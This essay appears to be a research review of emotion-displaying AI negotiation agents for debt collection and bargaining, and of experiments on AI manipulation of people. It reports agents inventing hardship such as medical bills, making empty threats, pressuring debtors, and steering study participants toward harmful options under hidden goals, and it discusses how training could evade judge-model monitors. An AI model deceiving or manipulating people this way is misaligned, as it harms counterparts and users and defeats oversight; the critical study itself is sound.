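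The researchers then asked six language models to answer as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile, 190 times for each question. All six wrongly gave the European American persona stronger engaging emotions than disengaging ones. Five also made this persona express engaging emotions more strongly than the Latin American personas did, the reverse of the human result. So the models misrepresented a group that is well covered in their training data. They may have been expressing the manners of a helpful assistant more than those of any country, but the study did not test this explanation.

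All six models agreed more closely with the Latin American data when the researchers wrote the prompts in English instead of Spanish. With these models, a developer who wanted an agent to behave appropriately with Mexican debtors would have been wrong to assume that Spanish instructions were safer. The six models are no longer current, but they include GPT-4o-mini, on which EmoMAS ran.

The answers also varied far less than people's, and making the models' output more random did little to help. This matters when developers use simulated debtors to train or test an agent. A hundred simulated Mexicans who react almost identically provide little more information than one, and a policy that suits them may fail with the many real people who react differently.

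A model can know a culture's norms for expressing emotion without following them in conversation. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that models' social judgement held steady across languages, but their emotional expression became less natural. Chinese was difficult because speakers often leave emotions implicit or conceal them. A model could therefore correctly describe how a collector should address a Chinese debtor and then write a message that sounds wrong, so a test has to examine the messages themselves.

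Even an instruction that seems unrelated to culture can have different effects in two languages. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiate over 12 second-hand listings and rentals from the United States. They ran the negotiations in English and Korean, with translated instructions that made the buyer cooperative or headstrong or gave it no particular personality.

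| Buyer's instructions | Agreement in English | Agreement in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| No particular personality | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |
| All negotiations | 52.5% | 77.3% |

The buyers' first offers hardly differed between languages. The gap appeared later, when Korean-language sellers conceded more. They also softened refusals and counter-offers about three times as often (11.7% versus 3.6%). Prices in completed deals were lower in Korean, but the deals in each language came from partly different sets of negotiations. With a second model, Qwen3.7 Flash, agreement was 13.9 points higher in Korean, but the uncertainty interval extended down to zero.

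The experiment provides no evidence about how Koreans negotiate. It also can't separate the effect of the conversation's language from that of the translated instructions' strength, since "headstrong" may sound milder or harsher in Korean. Either way, EvoEmo's instruction "You feel [angry]" might produce mild irritation in one language and fury in another, and a company would then treat customers differently under what it regards as a single policy.

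### When the average hides a loss

Training usually reduces all these reactions to one average. Suppose that showing anger earns the agent 10 points more than staying calm when the debtor belongs to group A. With a debtor from group B it earns 8 points less, because more of the talks break down. These numbers are invented. If a is the share of group A in the training population, the average effect of anger is

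10a − 8(1 − a) = 18a − 8.

This is positive whenever a is greater than 8/18, or about 44%.

| Share of group A | Average effect of anger | Effect with group B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.6 | −8 |
| 45% | +0.1 | −8 |
| 70% | +4.6 | −8 |
| 90% | +8.2 | −8 |

If the agent must treat everyone alike, training will favour anger in the last three rows. This happens even at 45%, where anger backfires with most debtors. As group B shrinks, the average result improves, but the result for each member of group B stays just as bad. A developer who looks only at the average would rate the policy highest in the last row, where group B is also hardest to notice.

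The 8 points measure the creditor's loss, not the debtor's. In the phone-selling experiment, participants who refused to give in to the angry buyer kept more points for themselves, so the anger hurt only the buyer. In the catering experiment, participants who refused lost the caterer they preferred. Debtors whose talks fail may face further charges or a court claim, which the average would not include.

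The gain from group A may also be smaller than it looks, because a reward computed from the agreed terms would not reflect the secret retaliation that Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef observed in *Beyond negotiated outcomes*.

If the agent could tell the groups apart, it would show anger only to group A and earn an average of 10a points. When group A makes up 70% of customers, this comes to 7 points instead of 4.6. A company therefore has a financial reason to sort its customers by culture.

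### What a group average says about one person

One objection is that such sorting stereotypes people, and the experiments give it considerable support. The largest effect on concessions that the researchers reported was in the third 2010 experiment, where cultural background explained 15% of the variance. Even there, if concessions roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would have conceded more than a randomly chosen Asian or Asian American participant in only about 72% of pairs, and the cultural prediction would have been wrong in the other 28%.

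Kopelman and Rosette note that norms and values differ greatly among people in Asian countries, and they repeat a warning against adjusting too much to an expected cultural difference. Dialectical thinking is more common in East Asia than in the West, but Hideg and van Kleef note that it also varies substantially within cultures. About half of the students in their car experiment were East Asian, and the researchers had to measure each student's thinking style to predict who would react badly to faked anger.

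Suppose that, in the invented example, individual reactions to anger vary around each group's average with a standard deviation of 18 points, which makes the average effects about half a standard deviation, as in the 2010 experiments. Anger would then backfire with 29% of group A and 67% of group B. An agent that was angry with A and calm with B would choose wrongly for 29% of A and 33% of B. The real spread is unknown because each participant in the experiments saw either anger or no anger, so the same person's reactions to both can't be compared.

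On these numbers, an agent that showed anger to everyone would choose wrongly for two-thirds of group B, while one that took culture into account would choose wrongly for one-third. One-third is still a high error rate for deciding how to treat a particular person. Group results are better suited to checking a policy. A company can use them to discover that anger drives away many customers in group B without assuming that any one customer will react that way.

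### Country settings, individual adaptation and a neutral style

Location is a poor guide to culture, which limits the value of giving the agent a separate payoff table or transition matrix for each country. All 467 participants in the 2010 experiments were studying in the United States, so an agent with a country setting would have treated them alike and missed the difference the researchers found. Language is no better a guide, since it would group Mexico with Spain.

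The settings would also need data that hardly exist. The experiments on anger with human participants cover only a few places and mostly students or managers. A developer who filled the gaps by asking a language model to play each nationality would risk importing the errors that Bhattacharyya and colleagues found, as well as the lack of variety. Even accurate settings would be unfair if the agent used them only to increase its reward, because it would show more anger to the people who give in to it.

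EmoMAS is meant to adapt to the individual, which avoids assumptions about nationality. But the agent must try a display to learn its effect. Suppose that a debtor is equally likely to be someone who gives up 10 points on average in response to anger or someone whose response leaves the agent 8 points worse off on average, and that reactions vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 18 points. After one angry message, the agent would guess the type correctly 69% of the time. To reach 95%, it would need about 11 angry messages. In a negotiation of 15 to 20 rounds, the agent would spend much of the conversation offending some debtors before it learned that anger is counterproductive with them.

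Display rules make it harder for an agent to adapt to individuals. The Japanese participants in the 1972 experiment smiled when someone was watching, and a debtor with similar habits may answer an offensive message politely. An agent would probably label that reply neutral or joyful and keep expressing anger because it had detected no harm. Individual adaptation would then work worst for the people most likely to hide their displeasure, on top of the recognition errors that affect everyone.

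Using a single neutral style avoids these experiments on people, but how people react to neutrality also depends on norms. Hideg and van Kleef dropped a neutral fundraiser from their field experiment because people in a pilot test found the lack of emotion very unusual for a charity. Kopelman and Rosette cite research in which Israelis sometimes saw American restraint as hypocritical. The software also may not produce the same neutral style everywhere. In the negotiations between copies of Gemini, the buyers without a personality differed most between English and Korean.

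A more limited rule is easier to defend. It could forbid the agent to show anger or contempt to anyone and let each customer choose how formal or direct the agent should be. Some customers would still find it cold or insincere. In the invented example with 70% of debtors in group A, the creditor would give up an average of 4.6 points per negotiation, and nobody in group B would lose a repayment plan because the agent pretended to be angry.

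## How the reward shapes the emotions an agent shows

A developer trains an agent by writing a reward, and a search program then tries out policies and keeps the ones that score well. Nobody picks the agent's emotions one by one, and anything the reward leaves out has no effect on the search. A developer who wants the agent never to show anger therefore has to write that rule in.

### Searching for EmoDebt's matrix

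EmoDebt's transition matrix has 49 probabilities, but only 42 are free to vary because each row adds up to 1. Long and colleagues set them with Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or computation. Here, each trial is a whole negotiation between two language models.

The search starts from the matrix based on psychological research and generates 20 random variations of it. The creditor's agent negotiates with each one, and the program records the reward. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates what other matrices would earn, on the assumption that similar matrices earn similar rewards. The program picks the candidate with the highest expected improvement,

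EI(P) = E[max(f(P) − f(P⁺), 0)],

where f(P) is the unknown reward of matrix P and f(P⁺) is the best reward so far. A matrix can rank highly because its estimated reward is high or because the estimate is very uncertain. The winner becomes the starting point for the next 20 variations. The search runs for ten iterations and stops early after five without a clear gain, so it tries about 200 matrices at most, which is few for 42 free numbers.

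The practice debts come from 100 invented cases. In each case, a business owes $15,700 and is between 32 and 359 days late. The cases also give a reason for the delay, the state of the debtor's cash flow (at worst a "complete breakdown") and an estimated probability of recovery, from 5% to 89%, but the reward uses none of this information.

These are the results before and after training:

| Creditor's model / debtor's model | Agreements | Agreed days ÷ creditor's target | Turns |
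|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% → 99.7% | 8.3 → 1.7 | 10.7 → 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini / GPT-5-mini | 83.8% → 95.9% | 10.4 → 1.4 | 12.3 → 4.0 |
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% → 69.3% | 11.8 → 5.1 | 11.2 → 5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-5-mini | 55.5% → 72.7% | 9.7 → 3.7 | 8.7 → 3.9 |

If the creditor wants payment in 7 days, the second row means the debtor gets about 10 days instead of 73. The simulation ends when the two sides agree, so nobody ever has to pay. A promise the debtor cannot keep therefore earns the same reward as one the debtor can keep.

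Averaged over the four pairings, the improvements are about 21% in agreements, 71% in the ratio of days and 52% in turns. Long and colleagues report averages of 31.1%, 86.5% and 67.5%, but those are the best figures for any pairing.

A larger problem is that the paper gives two baselines for GPT-4o-mini negotiating with itself. The agreement rate before training is 88.2% in the table but 68.2% in the text. Training added 11.5 points if the table is right and 31.5 if the text is. The table's figure is closer to those in the group's other papers, which used the same pairing on debts from the same set. The baseline was 90% in EmoMAS and 95% in EQ-Negotiator. Whether the psychological starting matrix helped also depends on which figure is right. Without training, it led to agreement in 83.4% of negotiations, which is above 68.2% but below 88.2%.

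The learned strategy seems to account for only part of the reduction in days. An agent that switched between emotions at random agreed to 3.6 times the creditor's target, compared with 8.3 times for the agent without emotions and 1.7 times for the trained one. Random emotions thus produced about 70% of the reduction, although more of the talks failed (72.8% ended in agreement).

### From neutral to sadness

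When GPT-4o-mini was paired with GPT-5-mini, training made the creditor agent more likely to move from neutral to sadness, raising the probability from 0.15 to 0.964. Long and colleagues suggest that the purpose is "potentially to elicit sympathy", which here would mean the debtor's sympathy for the creditor. They also suggest a more benign explanation, that sadness may make the talks more collaborative. The reward would be the same in either case because it depends only on the debtor agreeing to pay sooner.

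Negotiations in this pairing lasted four turns on average, so the creditor sent about two messages. If its agent began in a neutral state, as EvoEmo's does, the debtor saw little of its emotional policy beyond the jump to sadness. Most of the policy's other transition probabilities can have had little effect on the results. For example, when two copies of GPT-5-mini negotiated, the trained creditor moved from disgust to surprise with probability 0.569 and to happiness with probability 0.405. Long and colleagues call this pattern "potentially deceptive", but it may be largely accidental, because their trained policies mostly avoided disgust and the search had few chances to learn what should follow it.

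### A formula that favours delay

EmoDebt's reward is supposed to fall as repayment takes longer. The text describes a penalty that multiplies the delay by a term for the length of the talks, but the printed formula divides by the delay. For a deal reached in six rounds, with the scaling constant set to 1, the formula comes to about −1.8 divided by the number of days:

- 10 days scores about −0.18.
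- 100 days scores about −0.018.

The second score is higher, so a program that followed the formula would rank the debtor who pays three months later higher. Multiplying by the days would give about −18 and −180, which puts the two deals in the intended order.

The trained agents secured much shorter delays, so probably the program multiplied and only the printed formula is wrong. The results do not prove this, because random emotions also shortened the delays without any reward. The group's later systems use other rewards, so they do not settle the question. Anyone who builds a collector from the printed formula could train it to do the opposite of what the creditor wants, and an auditor who reads only the paper would check the wrong objective.

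### Breeding policies and training the words

EvoEmo uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a policy. Long and colleagues begin with 20 policies for a buyer, each with a transition matrix and a set of emotion sequences such as neutral, sad, sad, happy. The buyer haggles with a seller using each policy, and policies that earn higher rewards are more likely to become parents. Parents swap parts of their sequences, and random mutations replace some emotions with others. The program counts how often one emotion follows another in the resulting sequences and moves each matrix 30% of the way towards those frequencies. The best quarter of the policies pass to the next generation unchanged.

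The reward is the buyer's saving divided by 1 plus the logarithm of the number of rounds, or zero if there is no deal. In negotiations over 20 items from Craigslist, including bicycles, furniture and cars, buyers saved 11.4% and reached a deal 90% of the time after one generation. After five generations, they saved 41.7% and always reached a deal.

In both systems, training affects only the choice of emotion, and an unchanged language model writes the messages. *EmoDistill* also trains the wording, separately from the choice of emotion. It collects 8,000 negotiations between language models in each of four settings, with emotions drawn at random from a list of 28. One part of the system learns from these records which emotion leads to the best results in each situation. A smaller language model, with seven billion parameters, then learns to write the messages. It first imitates the top quarter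 of the recorded messages, then adjusts its wording to raise the scores a judge model gives each turn.

The reward for choosing emotions adds up the following quantity over the negotiation, with less weight on later turns:

(counterpart's concession) − (agent's own concession).

The reward then adds 2 for an agreement or subtracts 2 for a breakdown. On 20 debt cases held back from training, the full system scored 72.2 for utility, which is its average share of the possible gain, with failures counted as zero. A larger model scored 5.0 without emotional instructions and 40.6 with random emotions. As with EmoDebt, a large part of the improvement in debt negotiations came from simply having emotions to express. In the other three settings, random emotions did slightly worse than none.

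A matrix can learn when it is profitable to show sadness, but a model trained to write the messages can also learn which sad stories work, which is an added hazard. The judge that scores the messages rewards concrete proposals and use of leverage, and it penalizes vagueness, repetition and giving in. The criteria, as the paper summarizes them, do not include whether a message is true.

### The counterpart's missing term

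None of these rewards has a term for the counterpart's welfare. EmoDistill's formula includes the counterpart's concessions but counts them as a gain. EQ-Negotiator lists a payoff for the debtor beside every payoff for the creditor, but the selection rule Long and colleagues give uses only the creditor's payoff.

A reward based only on how quickly debtors pay could favour frightening them. Chengcheng Liao and colleagues (2021), cited by Long and colleagues, analysed real debt collection calls and found that strategies evoking happiness or fear sped up repayment, while provoking anger delayed it. The agent would receive the same reward for a cheerful debtor as for a frightened one if both paid on the same day.

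The starkest case is EmoMAS's disaster scenario, in which a robot negotiates with a trapped survivor over how long the survivor can wait for rescue. Long and colleagues instruct the robot to get concessions quickly, and they instruct the simulated survivor to claim it can hold out longer if the rescuers need more time. This concession helps the two sides reach agreement, but it would not make a real survivor's injuries any less serious. The paper's surgery scenario is better in this respect because its outcome score rises when the patient's wait gets shorter.

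Even among rewards that serve only the agent's own side, small differences can change which emotion wins. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, had language models buy and sell 350 real products, with one of six emotional conditions assigned to each side by prompt. There was no training. They ran every combination of emotions on five models, all since superseded. The last column here multiplies the first two, to show roughly what each emotion saved per negotiation when failures count as zero:

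| Buyer's emotion | Deals | Discount when there was a deal | Discount per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A reward based only on the price of completed deals would train the buyer to show fear. One that counted failed negotiations as zero, as EvoEmo's does, would train it to show happiness. A reward given at each turn for the seller's concessions could favour anger, because angry buyers drew the steepest price cuts from sellers, even though they almost never closed a deal. A developer might describe the aim of all three rewards as "getting a good price".

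The deal rates are low partly by design. In half the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's wholesale cost, so a pair that obeyed its instructions could not make a deal. The comparison between emotions is still informative because every emotion was tested with the same budgets. Luca and colleagues found results consistent with these when they gave the models only the name of the emotion, without advice on how to behave.

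### Empty threats and invented hardship

EvoEmo's negotiations contain outright deception. Long and colleagues describe sellers who reserved a good price for "immediate decision-makers", made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it, and threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. Under the instructions printed in the paper, the seller may not go above its previous offer, so it could not have carried out that threat.

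Long and colleagues attribute these tactics to EvoEmo's optimisation, arguing that a reward for the sale price gives a seller a strong incentive to lie. But EvoEmo optimised only the buyers. The sellers were ordinary language models whose prompts told them to get the highest possible price and promised a commission. Their deception shows that a model can bluff without emotional training. It may also have been a response to the trained buyers, but the paper only gives examples of the tactics and doesn't compare how often they occurred with and without buyer training.

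The buyers also deceived. One, bargaining for a car priced at $3,000, said in a shaking voice that $2,000 was "literally all I have left after my medical bills". Its instructions set a target price of $2,700, and it bought the car for $2,500. Another cried while bargaining for a chandelier, said $60 was all it could afford, and later said it would have to skip meals. Its target was $108, and it paid $100. The printed prompt includes the instruction to "use emotional tactics to influence seller" but doesn't mention medical bills or hunger. The model made up those facts to go with the emotion.

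Emotional display is hard to separate from lying when a language model writes the messages. A person can be sad without a reason, but a model writing a sad message in a negotiation tends to supply one. An emotional policy that is harmless as a table of probabilities for each emotion may therefore produce false statements once a model puts it into words.

### What a judge model can count

Two of the papers measure manipulation by asking GPT-5 to read the dialogues. For EQ-Negotiator, Long and colleagues counted four kinds of behaviour in negotiations with debtors who held a fixed emotion. Every count fell when they added the emotion module:

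| Average count per negotiation | DeepSeek-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological pressure | 1.00 → 0.85 | 0.35 → 0.20 |
| Manipulative language | 1.25 → 0.85 | 0.45 → 0.35 |
| Repeated or barely changed offers | 2.25 → 1.60 | 0.90 → 0.80 |
| Empathy without a real concession | 1.60 → 1.20 | 0.75 → 0.65 |

This is evidence that an emotional policy doesn't always make an agent more manipulative. However, the module also made negotiations shorter, which gave the agent fewer chances to manipulate. With sad, fearful, angry and disgusted debtors, DeepSeek-7B's negotiations fell from an average of about 10 rounds to 7.2. If the judged negotiations had similar lengths, manipulative language hardly changed per ten rounds (1.25 to 1.18) and psychological pressure rose (1.00 to 1.18). For GPT-4o-mini, whose negotiations shortened less, all four counts would still fall, with pressure going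 from 0.52 to 0.33 per ten rounds. Debtors benefit from a shorter conversation with fewer manipulative messages, but DeepSeek-7B's messages seem to have been about as bad as before.

In EmoMAS, the judge examined disaster negotiations in which the survivor used pressure tactics. EmoMAS combines three policies: a payoff table, a reward-trained table and a "coherence" policy that asks a language model which emotion would be natural at that point. Long and colleagues also tested each policy alone. The agreement rates below come from separate tests against ordinary counterparts, with GPT-4o-mini on both sides:

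| Policy | Manipulation under pressure | Agreements, disaster | Agreements, debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | 61.5% | 65% | 95% |
| Reward-trained table | 56.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Coherence | 42.4% | 46% | 85% |
| EmoMAS (all three) | 51.4% | 65% | 100% |

With the much smaller Qwen-1.5B, the manipulation rate was 64.5% for EmoMAS and 53.6% for the coherence policy. The policies that pursue a payoff manipulated more than the one that aims at natural behaviour, as one would expect if the objective were the cause. But the table has no row for an agent without an emotional policy, so we can't tell from these figures whether emotional policies in general raise or lower manipulation. It is also unclear what the figures are percentages of, because the printed formula divides the total number of incidents over all turns by the number of scenarios, which gives a count per negotiation that could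 exceed 1.

A count from a judge model is most useful for comparing two systems that the same judge read under the same definitions. Suppose the judge catches 80% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. A system that manipulates in 40% of conversations would score 44%, and one that manipulates in 60% would score 56%. Both scores are wrong and the gap between them is too small, but the systems are still in the right order. If the second system were subtler and the judge caught only half of its manipulation, it would score 38% and appear less manipulative than the first. Neither paper reports checking GPT-5's verdicts against those of human readers.

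How a measure is defined matters as much as its errors. EQ-Negotiator's measure of manipulative language includes expressions of surprise, so an honest agent that says it is surprised adds to the count. The measure can also miss a false claim, because a judge that sees only the conversation cannot know that the buyer with medical bills had $2,700 to spend. The counts describe only what the agents wrote, not how a person would have reacted.

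### The case for training as self-defence

*EmoDistill* justifies this work mainly as a way to protect agents from emotional pressure. Developers train language models to be polite and accommodating, and the paper argues that this is a weakness when a model bargains on someone's behalf. A counterpart could plead or threaten its way to a better deal at the user's expense. A debtor would benefit from an agent that stayed calm when a collector's agent feigned sadness.

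EvoEmo's results support the premise. Sellers without emotional training gave better prices to buyers using an emotional policy that EvoEmo had evolved than to buyers without one. GPT-5-mini sellers were especially responsive to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek sellers to sadness and fear. Gemini-2.5-Pro sellers hardly reacted to a buyer who kept up one emotion, so some resistance can come from the underlying model, but the evolved policies got better prices from them as well.

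The evidence that training protects an agent from manipulation is weaker. The EmoDebt paper presents its agent as a defence against debtors who exploit emotion, but its settings give the debtors no emotional instructions. Another passage mentions seven emotional strategies for debtors, without separate results for them. The results therefore show that the trained creditor could extract more from an ordinary debtor, which is a different skill from resisting a manipulative one.

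The other papers did test their agents against hostile counterparts. In the EQ-Negotiator tests, Long and colleagues instructed debtors to cheat, threaten, play the victim or refuse to engage. GPT-4o-mini got better results with the emotion module than without it. Small models with the module obtained faster repayment than large models without it when debtors threatened or refused to engage, but the large models did better when debtors cheated or played the victim. These results give some support to the defence, at least against threats.

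EmoMAS's test is harder to interpret. When patients used pressure to get earlier surgery, the agent without an emotional policy reached agreement in 20% of cases and EmoMAS in 50%, and the outcome score rose from 18.8 to 28.0. Long and colleagues define this score as how far the hospital shortened the wait it first offered, so the higher score means that the agent conceded more to patients who were pressing it. That may be good for the patients, but an agent that resists pressure should concede less, or at least no more than it would to a polite patient with the same illness.

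It is also hard to decide what counts as an attack. The simulated debtor who "plays the victim" talks about fear of bankruptcy, and many of the invented cases describe businesses whose cash flow has collapsed. A debtor in that position who said the same thing would be telling the truth. None of the tests compares a debtor who invents hardship with one who has it, so an agent could score well by disbelieving both. A collector trained this way would resist manipulation but would also treat honest people in trouble as liars.

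A more direct test would change only the counterpart's emotion and keep its offers and facts the same. A protected agent would agree to the same terms each time. An agent could pass this test without showing any emotion itself. One simple design would remove emotional language from incoming messages and pass only the offers and verifiable facts to the part that decides on terms. The group's papers do not compare their policies with such a filter, so they leave open whether an agent needs to show emotion to defend itself.

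The *EmoDistill* paper warns that others could use the method to build more manipulative negotiators, and says that the system should negotiate only with other agents and never manipulate human users. But its code is public, and nothing in the training restricts the system to negotiating with other agents. Debt collection is one of the four settings the paper trains it for, and a collections company would have to choose to respect that limit.

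### Penalties, forbidden displays and honesty

After finding deception in EvoEmo's negotiations, Long and colleagues call for rewards that penalise unethical tactics. They did not test one. The obvious version has a judge model flag manipulative conversations and subtracts a penalty λ for each flag. Suppose that manipulation gains the agent g points, that the judge flags a manipulative conversation with probability q, and that it wrongly flags an honest one with probability f. Honesty pays better when

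λ(q − f) > g.

If manipulation gains 10 points and the judge flags 60% of manipulative conversations and 20% of honest ones, the penalty for a flag must exceed 25 points to make manipulation score worse than honesty. Honest conversations would then lose an average of 5 points to false alarms. If training produced a style of manipulation that the judge flagged only 25% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 200 points, and honest conversations would lose an average of 40. The penalty works only while the judge recognises the manipulation, and training rewards the agent for finding forms that the judge misses. A developer should therefore use a separate judge, or human readers, to check the trained agent.

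A welfare term would address the omission more directly, and EQ-Negotiator's payoff table already contains the numbers for one. When the debtor is sad, a sad or neutral reply gives the creditor 3, but the sad reply gives the debtor 3 and the neutral one gives 2. Any positive weight on the debtor's payoff would therefore break the tie in favour of sympathy without reducing the creditor's payoff. When the debtor is angry, the creditor's best replies, surprise and neutral, give the creditor 2 and the debtor 1, while joy and sadness give the creditor 1 and the debtor 2. In that case, the agent would change its reply only if the debtor's payoff counted for more than the creditor's. These payoffs are guesses from psychological theory, and a serious welfare term would need evidence about debtors, such as whether they could keep up the payments.

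A ban on showing an emotion is easier to enforce than a penalty for showing it. In a transition matrix, the developer sets the column for anger to zero and rescales each row to sum to 1. The agent can then never select anger, whatever the reward. For EmoDebt, forbidding disgust as well would probably affect performance little, because the trained policies mostly avoided it anyway. But the agent could still move from neutral to sadness, the emotion behind the invented medical bills. Forbidding every emotion that can support a false story would leave the agent few emotions to show.

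EmoDistill's experiments show roughly how much worse an agent would do for its side without any emotional instructions. In the debt cases, a version trained only by imitation scored 69.8 with emotions and 55.0 without them. After further training with a judge, the scores were 72.2 and 38.4, and only half of the negotiations without emotions ended in agreement. With 20 test cases, chance could explain the smaller gap but probably not the larger one. The version that imitated good messages without emotion labels still scored far higher than the same model before training, which scored 8.8. On these figures, a company could get about three-quarters of the improvement from imitation without giving its agent an emotion to display, although the messages it imitates may still express emotion.

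The results for EmoMAS's coherence policy come closest to measuring a trade-off between manipulation and agreements. Compared with the full system, the policy's manipulation rate was 9 points lower, and its agreement rate was 19 points lower in the disaster scenario and 15 points lower in the debt scenario. Compared with the reward-trained table, its manipulation rate was 14 points lower, and it reached slightly more agreements in the disaster scenario, though on worse terms. So less manipulation doesn't always mean fewer deals. The coherence policy also wasn't designed as a safeguard. Long and colleagues instruct it to "apply appropriate pressure" from the eighth to the twelfth round, which may help explain why the judge still found so much manipulation. A policy built to avoid pressure might manipulate less and reach more agreements, or it might lose more deals.

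An honesty constraint best fits the deceptions in EvoEmo. The company running the agent knows whether another buyer exists, when an offer expires and how much the agent may spend. A program could check such claims in a draft message against the company's records and reject the message if any are false or unsupported. Unlike a judge that reads only the conversation, this program would have caught the empty threat to raise the price and the buyer's claim that $2,000 was all it had. The EvoEmo experiments did not measure how much the agent would lose by giving up those lies. The program would not stop a creditor's agent from truthfully saying that an account is overdue and adding that this makes it very sad.

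## What emotional influence by AI does to people

An AI debt collector appeals to emotion when it tells a debtor how sad their overdue account makes it. Whether this is also manipulation depends on the definition, and researchers who test AI's influence on people define manipulation differently.

### Two definitions and a borderline case

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation by how it works. It uses "persuasion" for any influence meant to change someone's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and gives the person facts and reasons they can examine. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and whether it also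 leaves them worse off is a separate question.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines manipulation as covert influence that serves hidden objectives, often through a person's biases and emotional vulnerabilities.

The two definitions classify most cases the same way, but not all. Suppose a shopping assistant secretly earns a commission on one product and recommends it by listing its real advantages. This is manipulation under the second definition because the objective is hidden, but arguably not under the first, because the shopper can still weigh what the assistant says. A companion chatbot that begs a user not to leave fits the first definition better than the second, because it is open about its aim but relies on guilt.

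Both definitions allow for emotion. A true warning that a missed payment will damage a debtor's credit record may be frightening, but the fear comes from a fact that matters to the decision. The software collector's expressed sadness is different because it doesn't change how much the debtor owes.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), contains a harder case. A user says goodbye, and the companion replies, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." De Freitas and colleagues count this reply as manipulative. If the companion then reminds the user of an appointment, neither definition gives much reason to object. If it has nothing to add and its developer favours such lines because they lengthen conversations, the message exploits curiosity for a hidden purpose, which is manipulation under both definitions. The wording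 is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which it is from that message alone.

### A dishonest adviser, with and without tactics

Researchers have used judge models to count manipulative messages between AI agents, but only experiments with people can show whether such messages work on people. Sabour and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 233 people each received advice from one of three versions of GPT-4o. Some participants considered three purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others considered three personal problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

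Each scenario came with a description of the user's needs and four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and a subscription whose fees would eventually exceed the user's budget. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the agent for at least ten turns.

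The neutral agent was instructed to give unbiased help. The manipulative agent had a hidden target. It would earn 100 points if the user came to prefer one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third agent had the same target and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency. All three had the participant's personality scores.

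| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

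The abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the manipulative one. These figures put the gap at about 27 points instead of 33, which is still large.

The added tactics made no clear difference. Participants' ratings of the options shifted somewhat more with the tactics for purchases and somewhat less for personal problems. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The percentages are consistent with groups of 37 to 41 people who made three decisions each. Even if those decisions were independent, the results for purchases would be compatible with the tactics raising harmful choices by about 11 percentage points or lowering them by about 14.

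The simpler agent could use tactics too. It was instructed to consider the user's emotions and the weaknesses associated with their personality before choosing a strategy, and a language model can flatter users without a list of tactics. The trial therefore compares an agent given a list with one that had to come up with its own tactics.

The manipulative agent that was given a list of tactics mostly tried to make people feel good. Sabour and colleagues classified 46% of its replies about personal problems, and 30% of those about purchases, as "pleasure induction". Only 5% and 2% were guilt trips. Between 76% and 87% of participants, depending on the group, found the manipulative agents helpful, not far below the neutral agent's 87% and 98%. In feedback on purchases, 11 of the 38 people who had used the agent with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 5 of 38 for the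 manipulative agent without the list. With personal problems, fewer than one in ten did so for either agent. An agent that learned to manipulate might therefore seem kind to the people it manipulates.

### Three countries and three subjects

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on a much larger sample of 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. They gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after receiving one-sided information.

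About a third of the participants got this information by flipping over cards on the screen. The others talked with the model for at least five turns. In both AI conditions, the model had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one side. In one condition, the researchers also instructed it to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the other, they instructed it not to deceive the participant or invent information.

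Participants could then act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser or giving up part of their bonus payment. The organisations and funds were fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until afterwards.

The results differed by subject. This table compares the AI conditions with the cards:

| Subject | Opinion grew stronger | Opinion changed sides | Agreed to a petition or advice | Committed money |
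|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often with AI | More often with AI | More often with AI | No clear difference |
| Finance | More often with AI, and most often with manipulative instructions | More often with AI | No clear difference | More often with AI |
| Health | Less often with AI that had no manipulative instructions | More often only with manipulative instructions | No clear difference | No clear difference |

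The weak results for health may not mean that people are harder to influence about their bodies. The cards worked unusually well for health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on this topic. Akbulut and colleagues think its safety training may be the reason.

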